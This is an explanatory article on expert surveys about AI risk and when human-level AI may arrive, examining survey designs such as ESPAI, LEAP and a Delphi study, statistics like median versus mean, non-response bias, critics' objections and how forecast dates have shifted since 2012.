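# What Experts Say About AI Risk, AI Timelines and How Well AI Is Understood

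## The surveys and how to read their numbers

Surveys of experts on artificial intelligence (AI) collect forecasts and opinions from people who build, study or try to govern AI systems. In an early survey in 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take for computers to show adult human intelligence, and about the risk that machines would one day take over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, list his poll among the forerunners of their own, which they ran in 2012 and 2013. Larger surveys have followed.

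This work covers two questions. The first is when experts expect machines to match people, and what good or harm they expect from AI. The second is whether anyone understands these systems well enough to explain and control what they do. An answer to one does not determine the answer to the other, since a researcher may expect human-level machines within ten years and also think that nobody will be able to say how they work. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that, despite rapid gains in capability, researchers could not explain in terms a person can follow how general-purpose models arrive at their outputs.

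Much of the evidence consists of numerical answers to surveys. How much a reader can conclude from them depends on how and when the organisers asked the questions and what they did with the answers.

### Four designs

The simplest design is a questionnaire sent out once. Müller and Bostrom emailed theirs to four groups, including the members of a Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited authors in the field, and 170 of 549 people answered. A survey like this records opinion at one moment, so it can't show how opinion changes.

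Organisers can also repeat a survey some years later. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The wording hardly changed over the first three rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). But each round goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues, so the answers may change because researchers have changed their minds or because different researchers have replied. The 2023 round made these two explanations harder to separate by recruiting from six venues instead of two, although *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports finding no notable effect on opinion.

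Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, tried to separate the two reasons by surveying a fresh sample in 2019 and writing again to all 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. They could match 49 of the 352 to their old answers. Those 49 had moved their forecasts later, while the fresh sample gave nearly the same date as the 2016 sample, but 49 people were too few to rule out chance.

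A standing panel makes that kind of comparison routine by regularly surveying the same people. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which tracks its members' views every month. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, whom it chooses for their record of accurate forecasts rather than their knowledge of AI. One weakness of a panel is that its members get practice at forecasting and may slowly become less like colleagues who never joined.

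In a Delphi study, experts see one another's answers and can revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. In September 2025, the experts rated the risks in their own areas and could add reasons. In October, they received histograms of everyone's ratings, along with the reasons with names removed, and could revise their ratings. They repeated this in November, and 214 of them finished all three rounds. The anonymity should stop people from deferring to famous names, and the repetition should remove disagreements that come only from misreading a definition. The written reasons matter because readers can't tell from the ratings alone whether the group learned something or merely drifted together.

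Unlike a survey, a forecasting tournament rewards accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages and were rewarded both for accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. (It lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but a post that Williams co-wrote with the institute reverses the numbers.) The second incentive makes sense because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for a long time. Only 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes when the institute wrote *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Although participants tried to persuade each other, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports large disagreements and very little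 convergence over the months of the tournament.

### The main surveys, and how old their answers are

The table lists the main surveys in order of fieldwork, the period when people answered. The ESPAI counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Survey | Organiser | Fieldwork | Respondents | Design | Results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Nov 2012–May 2013 | 170 | One-off survey | 2014 (short), 2016 (full) |
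| ESPAI 2016 | AI Impacts and collaborators | May–June 2016 | 352 | Repeated survey | 2017 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Centre for the Governance of AI and others | Sept–Oct 2019, corrected forms March 2020 | 296, plus 49 from ESPAI 2016 | One-off survey with a small panel | June 2022 |
| ESPAI 2022 | AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 | Repeated survey | 2022 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Forecasting Research Institute | June–Oct 2022 | 169 | Tournament | 2023 |
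| ESPAI 2023 | AI Impacts | Oct 2023 | 2,778 | Repeated survey | Jan 2024 |
| ESPAI 2024 | AI Impacts | Dec 2024 | 1,580 | Repeated survey | Sept 2026 |
| LEAP | Forecasting Research Institute | Monthly waves from 2025 | 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in Wave 2 | Standing panel | Wave by wave |
| Saeri and colleagues | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Sept–Nov 2025 | 272 | Delphi study | June 2026 |

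The LEAP row covers only the wave that ran from August 18 to September 15, 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Numbers differ from wave to wave.

The total number of respondents somewhat overstates how many people answered each question. AI Impacts puts most of its questions only to random subsets of respondents to keep the form short. Of the 2,778 people in its 2023 round, 1,714 gave dates for human-level machines and about 250 gave an estimate for any one of the 39 specific tasks. In the Delphi study, experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Zhang and colleagues received 524 responses but could use only 296 for their forecasts, mostly because the rest had skipped the forecasting questions.

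The last column matters because survey results can come out long after the fieldwork. ESPAI published its 2023 results about three months after fieldwork, but its 2024 results took 21 months. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the 2024 round in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, rightly warns that the data were more than eighteen months old when published. Because those results were not yet out in April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods from that month, still cites the 2023 round for its forecast date. News reports may call the 2024 round a "September 2026 survey", but its respondents were not reacting to the AI systems of 2026.

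Every survey in the table except LEAP finished its fieldwork before 2026, including the Delphi study. LEAP's eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the wave was still open on May 8, when the evaluation organisation METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to its benchmark of how long a task AI can complete, so some panelists will have answered before that news and some after it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes a newer poll of 103 researchers, which the publication Cybernews conducted in the first days of October 2026. That poll is more recent than the year's models, but it is small and has no earlier round to compare with.

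### Median, mean and quartile

Suppose ten researchers estimate the percent chance of some disaster, and their answers are 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 80 and 90. The median, the middle of the ordered list, is 5. The mean, the sum divided by ten, is 20.6. Eight of the ten answers are below the mean, and none is close to it. Without the two highest answers, the mean would be 4.5.

Quartiles divide the ordered list into quarters. Here the lower quartile is 2% and the upper quartile is 10%, so the middle half of the group gave answers between 2% and 10%. You couldn't tell this from the 21% average alone, or tell from the 5% median alone that two people in ten think disaster is more likely than not.

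On one version of ESPAI's 2023 question about extinction, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was also higher than the median in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the median year for an even chance of human-level machines was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 but none before 2012, so all the extreme answers were late ones, which raised the mean.

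Whether the median or the mean is better depends on the use. The median describes the person in the middle, and a few careless or exaggerated answers barely move it. This matters because Grace and colleagues found suspiciously many answers of exactly 0% and 100% to one set of questions and suspected that people had misunderstood them. The mean reflects how high the most worried researchers' estimates are, which the median ignores. If one of the ten researchers above is right but we can't tell which, each estimate should get a tenth of the weight, and the combined chance of disaster is the mean, 20.6%.

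LEAP's experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (a short list of famous open problems in mathematics). The median estimate was 60%, a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less. Those quartiles measure disagreement between experts, but each expert is also unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that disagreement and individual uncertainty each account for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. A confidence interval instead shows how precisely the survey has estimated the group's average, so it narrows as more people reply, even if they disagree as much as before.

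Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The analysts fit a smooth rising curve to the three points (a gamma distribution, chosen for convenience) and average all the curves year by year. A headline date such as "a 50% chance by 2047" is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%. If one researcher gives 90% by 2040 and another 10%, the average is 50% by 2040, a forecast that both would reject. The review from April 2026 calls the 2047 figure a median estimate, which is not quite accurate.

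Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and averaging them both require judgment. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the curves' parameters, whereas ESPAI had averaged the curves themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' data, this hardly changed the 50% year but made the curve steeper, so the choice matters more for the early and late dates than for the 50% year.

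### Conditional probabilities

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing assuming another is true, while an unconditional probability is the chance without that assumption. Many of the best-known figures about AI are conditional, and people tend to leave out the condition when they repeat them.

In their last question, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), their term for machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, will exist at some point, and then to judge how good or bad its effect on humanity would be. The overall chance of a bad outcome also depends on how likely HLMI is and on the risk from AI without it. Suppose a respondent gives a 30% chance of a bad outcome if HLMI arrives, an 80% chance that it arrives, and a 5% chance of a comparable disaster from AI if it doesn't. The overall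 chance is then 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 25%. If the respondent instead gave HLMI only a 10% chance of ever existing, the overall chance would be 7.5%.

ESPAI's dates are conditional too. ESPAI defines HLMI more strictly, as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks for a year on the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), the summary of the 2022 round, states this condition for all its HLMI dates. Without it, a researcher who sees a fair chance of a major war or a bad pandemic before then would presumably name a later year. The gamma curve also always climbs to 100% eventually, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot represent a respondent who thinks that human-level machines may never come.

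In the Delphi study, experts gave estimates under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue as they are, with no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Neither set of estimates is a forecast of what will happen, because that would also require judging how likely each scenario is. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the descriptions short to avoid anchoring experts on a particular budget, and they acknowledge that different experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

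Some percentages are forecasts of opinion. LEAP asked its panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress, and the average answer was 23%. The institute at first presented this as the probability of the scenario. After a blogger criticized this, it restored the question's wording, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share and the probability can differ a good deal, since a panelist who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

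### Time limits

"A 10% chance of catastrophe" is incomplete without a time limit. An event is at least as likely to happen within a century as within five years, because the century includes those five years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* applies this rule to its survey questions, some of which set a limit of 100 years while others set none. Anyone who gives 5% within 100 years must give at least 5% with no time limit.

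The rule does not work in reverse. If someone puts the chance of a disaster within 100 years at 20%, and the risk is the same every year, the chance within the next five years is about 1.1%. But few people who worry about AI think the risk is constant. Someone who expects dangerous systems around 2045 would put almost none of the 20% in the next five years, while someone who thinks the danger is close might put half of it there. So a 20% chance over the century is compatible with anything from zero to 20% over the next five years. If a question has no time limit, even the constant-risk calculation is impossible.

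This is why the Delphi study's figures can't be compared directly with ESPAI's. Saeri and colleagues chose a horizon of five years, short enough for experts to reason from visible trends, and asked about harms of at least a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. ESPAI's general question has no time limit and asks about human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human power. The shorter window pushes the Delphi figures down relative to ESPAI's and the milder event pushes them up, and readers cannot tell from either survey which effect is larger. Saeri and colleagues also call the comparison with the tournament difficult, because the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was 800 million deaths.

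Forecasts given in years from now also go out of date while they wait for publication. The Delphi study's five-year period began with its fieldwork and ends in September 2030, regardless of its publication date. The number of years may also shrink only because time has passed. AI Impacts' summary of the 2022 round describes its HLMI forecast as eight years shorter than in 2016 (37 years away instead of 45), but six of those eight years are just the time between the two surveys.

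## Who counts as an expert, and who answers

Survey answers also depend on whom the organisers ask. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to Grace and colleagues' review of earlier surveys. Both groups can claim expertise, one in AI and the other in forecasting.

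### Five kinds of expert

Most respondents in the largest surveys are authors at AI conferences. They know how current systems work and how fast their subfield has moved, which helps them forecast what AI will be able to do. This knowledge helps less with forecasting catastrophe, which also depends on how companies, governments and criminals behave. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors. In 2023, only 10.3% of these respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who expect little from a field tend not to join it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Such optimism needn't lower their risk estimates,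 since someone who expects very powerful systems may also expect dangerous ones.

Safety specialists study how an AI system could pursue goals its developers never intended, and whether anyone would notice in time. They know the arguments for catastrophe best, including the weak points. But many chose this work because they already thought the danger was serious, so the group's high estimates partly reflect who joins it. Their jobs and grants also depend on other people taking the danger seriously.

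Staff of AI companies see new models, and what goes wrong with them, before outsiders do. They also have a financial stake in their employer, and it's hard to tell whether that leads them to overstate or understate the risks, because a warning about very powerful AI can also advertise it. According to a Czech press report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encourages suspicion on this point because the company pays her.

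The employees the public hears from have also chosen to speak. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Coxon was making a claim about his colleagues, but two people agreeing in public can't show how many of the others share their view.

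Policy scholars study law, regulation and institutions, so they are better placed than engineers to judge whether a government would react to a warning sign, or whether competing companies would keep to an agreement. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts such questions, including who bears responsibility for addressing each risk. The experts put most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governance bodies. Scholars of regulation may be inclined to see problems that regulation could solve, and those who work on present harms such as discrimination may regard talk of extinction as a distraction.

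Superforecasters have shown that they can assign sensible probabilities to events, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. Over such short periods, predicting little change is usually right, and a forecaster with that habit could underrate a technology that breaks the pattern. A later section covers their record, which should help show whether their skill carries over to AI.

One person can belong to several of these groups or move between them. Hubinger is both a safety specialist and a company employee, and an academic who publishes at a conference this year may join a company next year.

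### How AI Impacts finds its respondents

ESPAI defines an expert by publication. For the 2023 round, the team listed everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six venues: the main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI), and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. This gave about 21,800 names, and the team found email addresses for 20,066. In the 2022 round, it had written to only a random half of the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML authors, because it was sharing the addresses with another survey.

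The team then tested whether payment would raise the response rate. It offered about a thousand people $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and invited another thousand without a reward. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Recipients got an announcement, a personal invitation and at least four reminders. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes.

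The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that researchers worried about risk would have no special reason to click. But it included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have worked out that the survey covered risk.

AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so about half of the respondents got a general question on extinction, a quarter got a version that named human inability to control AI as the cause, and a quarter got a version with a limit of 100 years. In total, 95% of respondents answered one of the three, though readers who notice only the version with the time limit sometimes conclude that few people answered any extinction question. Nearly everyone also answered a separate question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. Random assignment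 makes each subset representative of the people who replied, but not of the people who didn't.

The share of researchers who replied has fallen with each round. AI Impacts describes the 2016 response rate as somewhat higher than the 15% in 2023. The table compares the later rounds with other email surveys of researchers. Grace and colleagues supply the numbers for the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues and a 2022 survey of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues. The last two rows come from *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), which surveyed researchers on an unrelated subject.

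| Survey | Contacted | Replied | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 19,874 addresses | 2,052 | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 6,323 | 327 | 5% |
| Authors at CHI 2026 (human–computer interaction) | 3,010 | 128 | 4% |
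| Authors at AAAI 2026 | 3,445 | 98 | 3% |

The fall from 15% to 10% may be a little smaller than it looks, because the 2023 rate leaves out 1,607 addresses that bounced. On all 20,066 addresses, the rate would be 14%. The 2024 rate among the authors the team meant to reach is uncertain. Portfolio reports that the team discarded replies from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 of the 2,052 replies. Many of the people who didn't reply were presumably invited by mistake too.

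ESPAI's response rate is good compared with the others in the table. AI Impacts also cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. A survey with a typical response rate can still be biased. When nine in ten people don't respond, their opinions could differ a good deal from those of the people who do, and the organisers have to look for signs of such a difference.

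### Tests for non-response bias

The survey could overstate concern about AI if less worried people quit when they see questions about extinction. Few people quit in 2023. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and 96% of those who saw the average question answered it. In the FAQ that AI Impacts published in October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, works through a worst case in which the 5% who left early and another 5% who skipped the extinction question were the least worried people in the sample. The median answer to the extinction question would still be 5%. Her argument is weaker for the 2022 round, in which only 73% of respondents finished.

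For 2023, the team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share of people in industry was 61% as high among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66% as high. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These gaps bias the results only if the missing groups think differently, which Grace and colleagues also checked. Academics and industry researchers both gave a median 5% chance of extinction. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others and gave a median 10% chance of extinction, so weighting them by their share of the field would make the forecasts earlier and slightly more pessimistic. Women gave less extreme answers in both directions, but they are only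 about a tenth of the field. Respondents with 20 years or more in their field were a little less worried, with 48% giving at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 57.8% of all respondents.

The comparison reveals little about the companies that build the most advanced systems. "Industry" includes every firm whose staff publish papers, and the frontier companies publish less and less at the six venues. The researchers who ran the survey think people from these companies are probably under-represented, according to Portfolio. Reweighting the respondents can't fix this, because most of the missing people were never on the list.

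A third check is whether people who work on existential risk from AI skewed the result. Grace thinks they are probably more likely to take part, and a handful wrote to ask whether their colleagues had received invitations. She argues that they are too few to matter, since they would presumably be among the 10.3% who had thought a great deal about the social impacts. She also found that respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" had a median of 5%, the same as the whole group, so enthusiasts cannot have produced that figure.

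Two tables in the published paper appear to conflict on this point. One shows that 71% of people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The other gives a median of 5% for both those who had thought more and those who had thought less. If the groups are the same, both tables can't be right. The 71% looks like the mistake, because if it were right, the two groups in the first table would account for about 1,000 of the roughly 1,030 respondents in the survey who gave 10% or more, leaving almost none for the 970 or so people in between.

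None of these checks shows what non-respondents think. The closest attempt was in 2024, when the invitation included a link for people to explain why they were declining. Only 12 of the nearly 20,000 people invited used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One was concerned about campaigns to slow AI down, and the other thought that long-term risks were drawing attention away from systemic problems. Grace takes this as a hint that perhaps 10% of non-respondents don't respond because of their opinions, though she doubts the figure is that high. She suggests that a better test would be to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the extra respondents answer differently.

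### How far the silent majority could move the median

Suppose, in round numbers close to those of the 2024 survey, that the organisers write to 1,000 researchers and 100 reply, with a median estimate of 10% for the chance of extinction or something comparable. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the real answers as 1% and 25%. With those quartiles, 25 of the 100 would say 1% or less, 25 would fall between 1% and 10%, and 25 would say 25% or more.

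The 900 people who didn't reply could in principle put the median for all 1,000 anywhere. If they had all answered 0%, it would be 0%, and if they had all answered 90%, it would be 90%. So a reader has to ask how lopsided their answers would need to be to change the median substantially.

For the median to drop to 1%, 500 of the 1,000 must think the risk is 1% or less. Only 25 of those 500 would then have replied, or 5%, compared with 75 of the other 500, or 15%. Unworried researchers would therefore have to be a third as likely to reply as everyone else. By the same reasoning, the median rises to 25% only if the most worried were a third as likely to reply.

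If the unworried were instead half as likely to reply, they would make up 40% of the 1,000, and the median would be between 1% and 10%. The widest gap in the 2023 check, for people in industry, corresponds to a factor of about 1.6. People's opinions might affect whether they reply more than their employment does, but a factor of three would be large for an invitation that doesn't mention risk.

Nonresponse could easily shift the median by a smaller amount, because answers cluster at round numbers. In the 2024 data, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, according to Portfolio. If the share among everyone invited were 49%, the median would fall below 10%, quite possibly to 5%. Grace's own guess about deliberate abstainers would be enough to cause this. If 90 of the 900 nonrespondents stayed away out of disapproval and would all have said 0%, while the other 810 think like the people who replied,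 the median for all 1,000 would be the 45th-lowest answer among the 100 respondents, which is below 10%. The survey is therefore decent evidence that the typical researcher's figure is several percent rather than a fraction of one percent, but it can't show whether it is closer to 5% or 10%.

### The critics and Grace's replies

In early 2024, soon after the 2023 results appeared, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected researchers' objections to the organisers' interests, the questions and the choice of people to survey. Some of these researchers had been invited to take part.

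AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which support the effective altruism movement. The movement treats AI as a threat to human existence, and critics suspected that its concerns had shaped the questions. Grace told the magazine that her colleagues' beliefs are more varied than people think, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct. In the FAQ, she adds that funding for this work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. She also says that much of the money goes to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to introduce it deliberately.

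This is a good answer to a charge of dishonesty. It is a weaker answer to the charge that funders and organisers share an interest in extinction and so ask about it more than other researchers would, which could happen without any cheating. Grace has some evidence on whether this focus affected the percentages. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up in the survey, even as an example.

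Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that human-level machines will be built. The question on the long-run effects of such machines does require that assumption. The three questions specifically about extinction don't, and their median answers in 2023 were also 5% or 10%.

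His refusal is also an example of the bias that is hard to detect with the tests. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, and they could have seen up to three pages of questions first. If all 492 left because they thought the danger negligible, counting them as the lowest answers would lower the median for an extremely bad outcome from 5% to just under 5%. Most of them probably left for more ordinary reasons.

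Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that the questions ask about extinction without saying how it would happen or what the AI could do. Grace partly agrees in the FAQ. She writes that it isn't clear what "extremely bad outcomes" respondents have in mind, and that the share who mean literal extinction may be low. Specifying a mechanism would have made the answers easier to interpret, but they would then have covered only the chance of extinction by that mechanism.

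Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that busy senior people would do the same and leave the survey to their juniors. She was right about who replies, according to the citation data, but seniority made little difference to the answers. She also complained that the list of venues leaves out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Grace defends selection by venue as more transparent than hand-picking experts. But a transparent rule can still exclude a whole discipline, and ESPAI's rule excludes many policy scholars.

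Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, used a wider list for its 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. It drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, including some on policy, business and ethics. The 1,013 participants all lived in the United States and confirmed that their work or research related to AI. Pew's method includes people whom ESPAI misses, but it excludes experts living abroad. Among respondents to ESPAI's 2023 round who gave a date for high-level machine intelligence and named the region of their first degree, only about a quarter had studied in North America.

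### Smaller and self-selected samples

The 103 respondents to the Cybernews poll had published or contributed to work on AI and machine learning. Playtech notes that preprints counted, so respondents did not need to have passed peer review. Even if the 103 were a random sample of the field, a result near 50% could be off by about ten points either way. Ten respondents (9.7%) expect AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity.

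A few people can strongly affect the results of a small survey. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a survey of 50 researchers and experts by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. The highest estimates of the probability of catastrophe before 2050, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors, all at Chalmers in Gothenburg. If the newspaper had surveyed a different mathematics department, its highest estimate might have been much lower.

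The audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 gave far higher estimates of existential risk from AI than any ESPAI sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer for extinction or similar disempowerment was in the 40% to 60% band before the event and the 60% to 80% band afterwards. The event was a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a conversation in which the moderator raised counterarguments but nobody argued the other side. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the paper, gave the talk. About 180 people came and 89 answered both times. Only ten of them called themselves experts, and 13 were retired. The question also asked people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, which ESPAI's version does not. The paper acknowledges most of these weaknesses, and its figures describe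 the views of people who choose to attend such a talk.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, has recorded interviews with 22 people and published 12, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade says the group isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. The group includes only one person from Anthropic, a former employee. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from these 12 about what share of their colleagues fear extinction.

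Interviews let people explain their reasons, which ESPAI's percentages leave out. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and academia about whether AI could come to speed up its own development, and records why they disagreed. Twenty-five people are too few for a reliable percentage, but enough to show which arguments researchers on each side find convincing.

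## When experts expect human-level AI

Surveys don't all define human-level AI the same way, which is one reason their dates differ. ESPAI has used nearly the same two definitions since 2016.

One milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore any part of a task for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". So HLMI would arrive once someone could build such machines, even if no employer used them. The blogger thezvi calls this a very high bar in *AI Impacts Survey* because it covers every task, not only intellectual ones.

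The other is full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. The same instructions about juries and feasibility apply.

Other surveys use easier tests:

| Term and survey | What machines must do | Whom they must match or beat |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom's survey | Most human professions | A typical person |
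| HLMI, ESPAI | Every task, more cheaply as well as better | Human workers |
| FAOL, ESPAI | Every occupation, more cheaply as well as better | Human workers |
| AGI, LEAP | Every occupation that is mainly non-physical | A professional at the 90th percentile |
| AGI, Cybernews poll | A wide range of intellectual tasks, including some outside the system's original training | A well-trained person |

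AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term that each survey has to define. LEAP's definition excludes jobs that are mainly physical, which makes its AGI easier to reach than ESPAI's HLMI. The definition is still demanding, because in every remaining occupation AI has to outperform a professional who is better than nine in ten colleagues. A system that outperformed almost every accountant, programmer and lawyer but was only an average translator would not qualify.

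Machines that met ESPAI's definition of HLMI would almost certainly meet all the other definitions, so anyone answering consistently would give HLMI the latest date. The survey results don't follow that order.

### The dates since 2012

The early reference point is Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which the median estimate was a 50% chance of HLMI, on the easier definition, by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The next table shows the years in which ESPAI's combined forecast reached 50%. The figures for the 2016 to 2023 surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

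| ESPAI round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Some reports give 2059 for HLMI in 2022. The Grace and colleagues preprint explains that small changes to the code and the data cleaning later moved it by a year.)

The combined forecasts reach a 10% chance much sooner. The 2022 round gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029, and the 2023 round gave the same chance by 2027, four years after people answered. For FAOL, the 2023 round gave a 10% chance by 2037.

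The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. The questions stayed the same, so new wording can't explain the jump. Grace and colleagues also found that the change between 2022 and 2023 was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001), based on the respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities.

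The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that forecasts changed little before 2022, since its fresh sample gave nearly the same date as the 2016 respondents. However, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues reworded the definition of HLMI, so much of their data isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's.

Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. ESPAI respondents also estimate when each of 39 tasks will be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI to do it within a year if it chose to. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The average change was small partly because most of these tasks were less than ten years away, so their dates couldn't have moved 13 years as the HLMI date did. But of the 18 tasks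 that go back to 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds than in the first. The HLMI jump therefore looks more like a changed impression of the field as a whole than the sum of many small revisions.

The 2023 forecasts for the hardest tasks are also hard to reconcile with the HLMI date. Respondents expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19 years, prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 22, and solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. They expected HLMI, which covers every task, in 24. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since human mathematicians haven't solved the open problems either, but respondents who had based their HLMI date on forecasts for particular tasks would probably have named a later year.

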